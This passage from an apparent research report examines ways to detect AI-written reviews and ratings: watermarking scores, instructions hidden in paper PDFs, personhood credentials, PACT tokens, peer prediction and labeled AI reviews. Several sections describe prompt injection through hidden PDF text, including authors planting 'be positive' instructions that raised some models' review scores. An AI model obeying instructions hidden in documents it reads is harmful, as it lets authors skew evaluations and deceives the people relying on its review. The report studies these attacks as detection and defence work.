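A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A five-point score has at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and only if all five scores are equally likely. Once the AI has read what it is rating, the score has much less entropy. If the AI would give an answer a 4 with 80% probability and a 3 or a 5 with 10% each, the score has about 0.9 bits. DeepSeek-V3's confidence rating, which was a 4 in 99% of reviews under one prompt, has about 0.1 bits at most. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues point out that no watermark is possible when only one response is acceptable.

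Suppose an AI company tried to mark scores anyway. For each rated item, the key could randomly set either the odd or the even scores as green. The model's own score would be green half the time, and when it wasn't, the model would sometimes move it by one point. If the model changed a share δ of its scores this way, the green share would rise from ½ to ½ + δ. To catch 95% of marked raters while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others, a detector would need about 5.6/δ² scores per rater when δ is small.

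| Share of scores changed by one point | Scores needed from one rater |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 14,000 |
| 5% | about 2,200 |
| 10% | about 550 |
| 50% (every score is green) | 10 |

This scheme would have a major advantage over detectors that look for natural differences, because the key makes a new random choice for each item and even a harsh or eccentric person would match it only half of the time. But a conference reviewer who gives five scores to each of three papers provides only 15 scores. A text watermark that raises the green share to 65% needs about 240 tokens for the same error rates, and a single review would often be long enough. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), reviews written by 12 models averaged between 194 and 516 words, depending on the model.

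A labeling company could collect 2,200 scores from one worker, but to add a watermark, the AI company would have to make its ratings slightly wrong for every honest customer. The watermark would also be fragile, because a program that asks for percentiles and converts them into ratings, as Guo's did, would erase it even if no one meant to.

### Hiding an instruction in the paper

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how conference organizers can watermark LLM-written reviews without the AI company's help, by altering the PDF that a reviewer may upload to a chatbot. The organizers draw a phrase at random from a long list and hide an instruction in the PDF for any LLM that writes a review to include the phrase. Software can read the instruction, but people normally can't see it. If the phrase appears in the review, the organizers have strong evidence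 that an LLM helped write it.

The method's main strength is its guarantee against false accusations. Suppose that the list has *N* phrases and a human review happens to contain *k* of them. The reviewer doesn't know which phrase the organizers drew, so the chance that her review contains it is *k*/*N*. Adding up these chances for all human reviews gives

chance of at least one false flag ≤ (total matches between reviews and list) / *N*.

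One of the lists contained 109,989 made-up citations, each combining a common surname with a year. Rao and colleagues checked 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found an average of 0.032 matches per review. That is about 320 matches in total, so the chance of wrongly flagging even one review would have been about 0.3%. A list of 1,000 rare technical terms would have led to about 46 false flags, because the average review contained 4.6 of the terms.

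The organizers can count the matches before looking up which phrases they drew. If there are too many matches, they can exclude some reviews or phrases from the test until the total is low enough. When Rao and colleagues limited the chance of even one false flag to 0.1%, they still caught 92 of 100 AI reviews that contained a planted citation. With the usual correction for multiple tests, they would have caught none, because with about 10,000 reviews the false positive rate for each would have had to be below one in ten million, and the list of phrases was too short to reach that rate.

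In tests on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the citations appeared in up to 98.6% of reviews on average, depending on how the researchers hid the instruction. When another LLM reworded the reviews, 94% to 100% of the citations remained, but none of the planted opening phrases did.

### What ICML found

ICML's hidden instructions in 2026 were a version of this method. Agarwal and colleagues report that the organizers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. The second phrase makes false flags much rarer. If every human review contained eight of the dictionary's phrases by chance, the organizers could expect two or three false flags among 53,000 reviews with one planted phrase per paper. With two, the chance of even one false flag would be about 1 in 10,000, the same as ICML's published figure.

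The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. For 51 of them, it flagged more than half of their reviews. The organizers deleted all the flagged reviews and removed those 51 people from the reviewer pool. Checking the flags by hand let them rule out reviews that merely mentioned the hidden text.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions over 80% of the time. But the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to get around. They expected to catch only the most careless reviewers. These weaknesses help explain why they flagged much less LLM use than reviewers admitted to in the anonymous survey.

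### Models that ignore the instruction

Another possible reason is that the chatbots reviewers used were less likely to follow hidden instructions. Between January and March 2026, Ma and colleagues uploaded 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals to the websites of five chatbots. They tested two model versions of two of the chatbots, for seven settings in all. A simple instruction at the end of the paper, similar to the one Rao and colleagues had tested, produced the planted phrases in only 16% of reviews. The rate was 51% for one version of Qwen and zero for both Kimi and Doubao. The best of the researchers' own placement methods raised the average to 84%. Their invisible instructions cannot work on a chatbot that reads each page as an image.

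The choice of phrases also matters. Ma and colleagues asked chatbots to include two common expressions, "In summary" and "Specifically", which appeared together in 0.05% of the 90,034 ICLR 2026 reviews they checked. At that rate, about 37 of NeurIPS's 75,000 reviews would be flagged even if no chatbot had followed an instruction. Longer phrases almost never appeared together by chance.

*SemTrace* hides the mark in the review's content. For each paper, the method finds 12 pairs of true facts and chooses one from each pair. A hidden instruction tells an AI reviewer to mention the chosen facts without changing its score or criticism. A language model then checks which facts the review contains. The AUROC was 1.00 on ICML papers and 0.99 on ICLR papers. After another language model reworded the reviews, the detector still caught 68% and 92% of them, respectively, with no false positives.

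These results come from a single model writing in a fixed format, and the unmarked comparison reviews were also AI-written. *SemTrace*'s guarantee against false flags is also weaker than Rao and colleagues', because it always chooses six facts from each side of the pairs, which allows only 924 combinations. Most of its protection therefore comes from choosing facts that reviews rarely mention, and human reviewers might mention them more often than the test model did.

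A bigger problem for all these methods is that AI companies have good reason to make their models ignore hidden instructions, because dishonest authors use them to get better reviews. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to two sources from late 2024 that were meant to expose the weakness, not exploit it. Li, Xiong and colleagues hid an instruction to be positive in 898 papers. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the score 76% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash but only 9.5% for GPT-5.4.

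A conference that wants fair AI-assisted reviews should prefer the second model, but that model would probably be harder to catch with a hidden instruction. Tests by Ma and colleagues already show signs of this trade-off. When ChatGPT moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the average success rate of the planted phrases fell from 57% to 39%, because the newer model more often treated the instructions as malicious. Ma and colleagues argue that AI companies shouldn't block every hidden instruction, since some serve a good purpose. But a chatbot can't easily distinguish a conference's instruction from an author's, and companies have little obvious reason to leave a security hole open for conferences.

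### Reviewers who copy only the score

Planted phrases and facts can reveal AI use only if the chatbot's text ends up in the review, so they miss a reviewer who copies only the chatbot's score.

A hidden instruction could specify a score instead, but an honest reviewer would often give that score anyway. Worse, if an AI reviewer obeyed, the false score could decide whether the conference accepted the paper.

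A labeling company has more freedom because it can add test comparisons and throw away the results. Each one would contain hidden text instructing an AI judge to prefer answer A or answer B, chosen by a coin toss. An honest worker would match the coin half the time, whatever her tastes. If chatbots followed the hidden instruction 84% of the time, about 25 test comparisons would be enough to catch 95% of workers who always copied the chatbot while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of honest ones. If they followed it only 16% of the time, the company would need about 870. These rates come from written reviews, and nobody seems to have published such a test for preference labels. The test would miss any worker whose chatbot never received the hidden text. Still, it is one of the few ways to get strong evidence of AI use from clicks alone, because the company doesn't need to know how people or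 AI systems normally judge.

### Fairness

NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist who sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, saw some of the instructions that way. He assumed the first paper's authors were cheating and rejected it, then changed his mind when he found hidden instructions in a second paper. Other reviewers may have blamed innocent authors without discovering their mistake. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize the papers, but that didn't help authors whose reviewers never asked. People who use screen readers may also hear the hidden instructions.

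Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the phrases were also the same, Rao and colleagues' guarantee wouldn't apply, because it depends on a random draw for each paper or review. One of the NeurIPS phrases was "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write.

Auer also objects to the method in principle, because he thinks setting traps for reviewers damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support". Shah is not a neutral judge, but ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they were happy with either policy. Ma and colleagues recommend that conferences announce the use of hidden instructions in their guidelines. ICML flagged hundreds of reviewers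 after the method had become public, which suggests that announcing the instructions wouldn't make them useless.

Enforcement is still uneven, because two reviewers can break the same rule in the same way and only the one whose chatbot follows the hidden instruction gets caught. A planted phrase also shows only that an LLM contributed to the text, not what the reviewer used it for. That is enough evidence under a complete ban, but under ICML's permissive policy, the phrase might have been added during a permitted use, such as polishing.

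The punishment can also affect people who did nothing wrong. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if a reviewer breaks the LLM policy, the conference may reject every submission that lists her as an author, regardless of its merit. In 2026, ICML rejected a paper only when the offender was the person designated to review in return for its submission. Even then, her co-authors had their paper rejected because of a review they had probably never seen.

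## Verifying people and rewarding information instead of detecting machines

Hidden instructions, like the other methods so far, depend on recognizing AI involvement in what someone submits. An organization can rely less on recognizing it by checking that a person is behind each account, paying for information that a chatbot can't supply, or accepting AI judgments openly.

### Credentials for people

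A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, base the idea on two things that AI systems can't do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. It would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check relies on something that happened offline, such as an office visit or the steps needed to get a passport.
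2. When she signs up for a website, her device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential and hasn't yet used it on this site.
3. She gets a pseudonym that works only on that site. Neither the issuer nor other sites can use the credential to connect it to her activity elsewhere, even if they share their records.
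4. The credential expires or requires her to prove again that she is its owner, which makes it harder to steal or sell.

Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, so that no single one controls access. A person can then hold one credential from each issuer, so a site that accepts five issuers has to allow for up to five accounts per person.

Such a limit would be useful on a leaderboard. Suppose the site accepts one issuer and allows ten votes per person. Someone who wants to cast 1,000 votes would need 100 people's credentials. If credentials rented for $20 each (an invented price), the votes would cost $2,000, compared with at most $5 for solving CAPTCHAs. An AI company could still afford this, but it would have to trust 100 accomplices to keep quiet. Credentials also make bans more effective, because a banned user can't simply open another account.

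### What a device can prove

Device attestation checks the machine instead of the person. The manufacturer builds secret keys and protected code into a phone or computer so the device can prove to a website what software it is running. If the software is approved, the site assumes the visitor probably isn't a bot.

Mozilla's *PACT* describes two versions. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which the company abandoned in 2023, would have shown sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, give each user a limited supply of one-time tokens that sites can't link to each other. Mozilla objects that both give manufacturers too much power over which software people can use on the web. Mozilla has an interest in the matter because its browser depends on other companies' devices, but the concern is reasonable.

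A more basic problem for ratings is that one person can own many devices. Software can also operate an approved device, as Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* (2026) points out. Attestation therefore makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't show that a person is using each one.

### The protocol from Cloudflare and the browser makers

On June 22, 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Shopify and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge. According to the announcement, sites with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'" would issue anonymous tokens that visitors could show to other sites to prove "that a human is in the loop". TechSpot noted that it wasn't clear what strong knowledge of personhood would mean in practice.

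Mozilla's technical account describes the more modest goal of limiting how much any one visitor can do. An "Anchor" is a site where a visitor has something hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. It gives her browser anonymous "Endorsements". When she visits another site, her browser trades an Endorsement for a "Credential" from that site's "Moderator", which is often the site itself.

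The Credential contains a hidden counter that the Moderator can raise after good behavior and lower after abuse, without ever seeing its value. The site learns only whether the visitor is within its limit. The Moderator learns that one of its trusted Anchors vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

A valid Credential doesn't prove that a person is present. Mozilla's plan lets an AI agent carry its user's Credentials, or lets the company that operates the agent vouch for it. This makes sense for a shop, which may be willing to sell to an agent, but a survey company needs to know whether the agent answered the questions.

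| Mechanism | What the site learns | How an AI rating can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A person who hasn't used this credential here before is signing up | She copies a chatbot's rating or hands over her account |
| Device attestation | The device runs approved software | A program operates the device, or its owner copies a rating |
| PACT | The visitor is within the site's limit | An agent carries its user's Credential, or the user copies a rating |

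PACT's privacy also makes detection harder. A site can't tell whether two visits used the same Credential, so it would need a login to link one person's votes and look for suspicious patterns. The pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues propose are more useful here, because a site can follow one pseudonym's votes without learning the person's name.

PACT is still far from a web standard. Trouton (2025), who works at Google, proposed it for discussion in an anti-fraud group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in December 2025. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in May prioritized sparing users repeated checks by letting one site rely on a check that another had already done.

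Under a new name, the design then moved toward the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) published the first draft of *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* on July 6. It was an individual draft, which the IETF hadn't adopted, and it expires on January 7, 2027. The IETF has created a mailing list to discuss the design, but the list doesn't belong to a formal working group.

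PACT was still not live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). Prosopo, which sells a competing product, says Microsoft began testing something similar in an experimental version of Edge in August. A user who has recently solved a CAPTCHA on one participating site can skip it on another. Apple wasn't among the partners Cloudflare announced, so it is unclear whether Safari users will benefit.

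### Exclusion, privacy and lending

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A survey that requires a government-backed credential would leave them out, along with anyone who distrusts the system. Suppose 10% of a population lacks credentials, and 70% of this group supports a policy, compared with 50% of everyone else. A survey of credential holders would find 50% support when the true figure is 52%, an error of two percentage points. If AI supplied 1% of the answers, it could change the result by at most one point, so a credential requirement can distort a survey more than the AI answers it is meant to keep out.

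PACT lets people without an Endorsement get a Credential in other ways, such as solving a CAPTCHA, so that they aren't locked out, but attackers can use these routes too. A Moderator also can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give all endorsed newcomers the same initial access. In practice, this is only as much as it would give someone endorsed by the weakest Anchor.

Credentials don't stop all tracking either, because websites can still recognize people by their browsers. A respondent who fears that a government-issued credential could expose her might not answer sensitive questions honestly. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents.

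People can also sell or lend access. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to AI systems, if sites don't limit how many accounts one credential can open. They argue that limits greatly reduce the damage, since a propagandist with one account can do much less than one with thousands. This is less reassuring for a survey platform, where even one lent account could affect a great many studies. The 408 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues studied averaged about 1,750 submissions each. To catch people who hand over their accounts, Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, which again requires detecting AI from its behavior.

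### A verified person can still copy

A credential shows who submitted a judgment but not who formed it, which is its main limitation. Real people submitted all 7,100 ChatGPT-assisted answers in Sehgal and colleagues' data, so a perfect personhood credential would have stopped none of them. Conferences already know who their reviewers are, yet many reviewers still use chatbots against the rules.

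Stopping people from copying requires some control over how they work, or at least some knowledge of how they have worked before. Sessions supervised in person offer the most control, because participants leave their phones outside the room and use a computer that can't reach a chatbot. Supervision by webcam is cheaper, but the camera may miss a second screen. Both cost far more than an ordinary online survey, and people may be less candid when somebody is watching.

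A company could instead supervise a small sample and compare it with the rest. On the five-point scale from the earlier example, 400 independent supervised ratings would estimate the human average to within about 0.12 points. But if 10% of the unsupervised ratings came from that example's AI, their average would shift by only 0.02 points. A supervised sample of this size can therefore reveal a badly distorted dataset, but not light AI use. It also provides trustworthy human data, even if no one identifies the cheats.

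Long-term panels, which survey the same people for months or years, give researchers less control but a longer record of each person. A panel can recruit people through random postal addresses, compare their new answers with old ones, and bring some of them in for supervised sessions. Members also have more to lose if a place on the panel is valuable and hard to regain. But a trusted member can start using a chatbot at any time, and a change in her answers may only mean she has changed her mind. Panels also don't suit every purpose, since people who have answered hundreds of surveys may no longer respond like newcomers.

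Worker-level vetting takes the least extra effort of these options because it uses work that people already do. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, since a few workers account for most AI use. A researcher running one study may have only one answer from a heavy AI user, while the platform has hundreds.

Vetting can also help with ratings, which leave little evidence of copying. If a worker often pastes chatbot text into open questions, a platform has good reason to keep her out of ratings-only studies. This check would miss someone who uses a chatbot only for ratings, so the platform should also include some test items with bounded responses.

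For most survey platforms, vetting everyone and supervising a small sample seems the best value. Full supervision makes more sense when a few hundred judgments will decide something important.

### Paying for information

Peer prediction rewards people for answers that help predict other people's answers. It doesn't require an answer key, so it can work for opinions. Zhang and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The method Zhang and colleagues use to catch workers who copy an LLM, described earlier, is a version of peer prediction. A buyer can also use the scores to set pay.

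Suppose Ana and Ben each judge whether a chatbot's answers are good or bad. Each calls half of them good, and they agree on 80% of the answers. If Ana calls an answer good, the chance that Ben does too rises from 50% to 80%, so her judgment contains information about his. If she decided by tossing a coin instead, the chance would stay at 50%.

A simple score is how often two raters agree on the same question minus how often their answers match across different questions. Ana and Ben agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions, so their score is 0.30. If both called everything good, both rates would be 100% and the score would be zero.

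The score fails if Ana and Ben both copy the same chatbot. Suppose it rates half of the answers good and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Ana and Ben then agree on every question but on only half of the mismatched pairs of questions, which gives them a score of 0.50. They earn more than honest workers, but the buyer learns only what one query to the chatbot would have revealed.

Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing answers only within groups of questions that a chatbot labeled the same way, so copied answers earn no credit. Suppose Ana and Ben, when honest, each agree with the chatbot 70% of the time and agree with each other 80% of the time within each group.

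| What the two raters do | Simple score | Score among questions with the same chatbot label |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One judges honestly and the other copies the chatbot | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both call everything good | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple score, copying pays less than honesty if nearly everyone else is honest. But once more than a quarter of workers copy the same chatbot, copying pays more, which would tempt the others to copy too. Under the second score, copying never earns anything in this example. The honest pair earns 0.22 for what they both noticed and the chatbot didn't.

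Real chatbots don't always repeat themselves, so the correction is less exact in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that two runs of the same model were still somewhat related after accounting for a third run. That relationship was weaker than the one between two people's answers, so honesty still pays better than simply copying. The correction is weaker when the buyer guesses the wrong model, so they suggest scoring each worker against several likely models and using the lowest score.

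In their simulations, this method was most useful when many workers copied the same model. On preference comparisons with varying mixes of cheaters, its 10th-percentile AUROC was 0.77, while those of the four older methods were between 0.40 and 0.45, worse than guessing. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, its average AUROC was 0.85 to 0.94. Older methods can do better when only a few workers cheat or when each uses a different chatbot, because the cheaters' answers then differ from most other workers' answers.

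Basing bonuses on the scores avoids accusing anyone, since a worker who copies doesn't earn the bonus. The bonus has to cover the extra time that honest work takes. If copying saves 20 cents' worth of time per question and honest workers score 0.22 higher on average than copiers, the bonus must be at least 91 cents per point. Scores are also very noisy in small samples. If questions were independent, an honest worker's average would typically vary by about 0.05 over 180 questions, but by 0.37 over three. Peer prediction could therefore work for a labeling company, but a conference that paid reviewers this way would mostly be rewarding luck.

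The method also works for written answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, a participant's reward for each pair of answers is

log P(other answer | her answer) − log P(other answer).

If seeing her answer doubles the estimated probability of the other answer, she earns log 2. Answers from the same chatbot would probably also predict each other well, so this version needs a similar correction.

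An adaptive generator is a harder problem. A model trained to predict human ratings could learn patterns that people share but the buyer's chatbot misses, and a worker who copied its answers would earn the bonus. The buyer could use an equally good model to label the questions, but this would also lower honest workers' scores. If the model already captures everything that raters have in common, the rest of an honest worker's judgment won't help predict anyone else's, and she earns nothing.

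Peer prediction measures shared information, so even without AI, a person with unusual tastes scores zero if her opinions are unrelated to other people's, however carefully she thinks. A buyer who wants a full range of opinions therefore shouldn't base all of a worker's pay on peer prediction scores.

### Accepting labeled AI judgments

If a judgment has to be good but doesn't have to come from a person, an organization can get it from an AI system and label it as such. The largest deployment of this kind in peer review so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to King and Worthington, the conference added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

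The best evidence for going further is King and Worthington's own study, in which AI reviews outperformed those of human experts. The human reviews came from a service that gives university faculty comments on drafts before they submit them to journals. These reviews set a demanding standard, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. GPT-5.5 compared the AI reviews with the human ones. To check whether GPT-5.5 was simply biased toward AI prose, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs and also preferred the AI reviews.

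This is strong evidence that AI can give authors useful comments. It is weaker evidence that AI can decide which papers to accept, because the service told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the comments improved the papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewers. If the same model reviewed every paper, its blind spots would affect every review.

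Two other recent comparisons they cite disagree with each other. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Labeling an AI review lets an editor decide how much weight to give it. Without labels, she might treat two reviews from the same model as independent. A labeled review can also help her judge the human reviews by letting her see what they add to it. Zhang and colleagues sketch a way to measure this, in which GPT-4 turns each review into 19 numbers and their method then compares them, though they describe it as a preliminary step.

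Labeled AI judgments can't replace people when the goal is to measure human opinion. Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a new bus lane. A model trained on last year's surveys estimates 60%, but support has since fallen to 52%. A million answers from the model would give a very precise estimate that is eight points too high. Answers from 400 randomly chosen residents would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but on average they would give 52%.

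The city could discover the model's error only by asking people. Even if the model were exactly right, residents might object that nobody had consulted them. The same applies to preference labels when a developer wants to know what its users like rather than which answer is more accurate.

AI answers can still help in such cases if they are labeled. The city needs to know which answers came from people so that it can compare the model's predictions with the 400 residents' real answers, estimate the model's average error and correct for it. If the model predicts differences between residents well, the corrected estimate will be more precise than the 400 answers alone.
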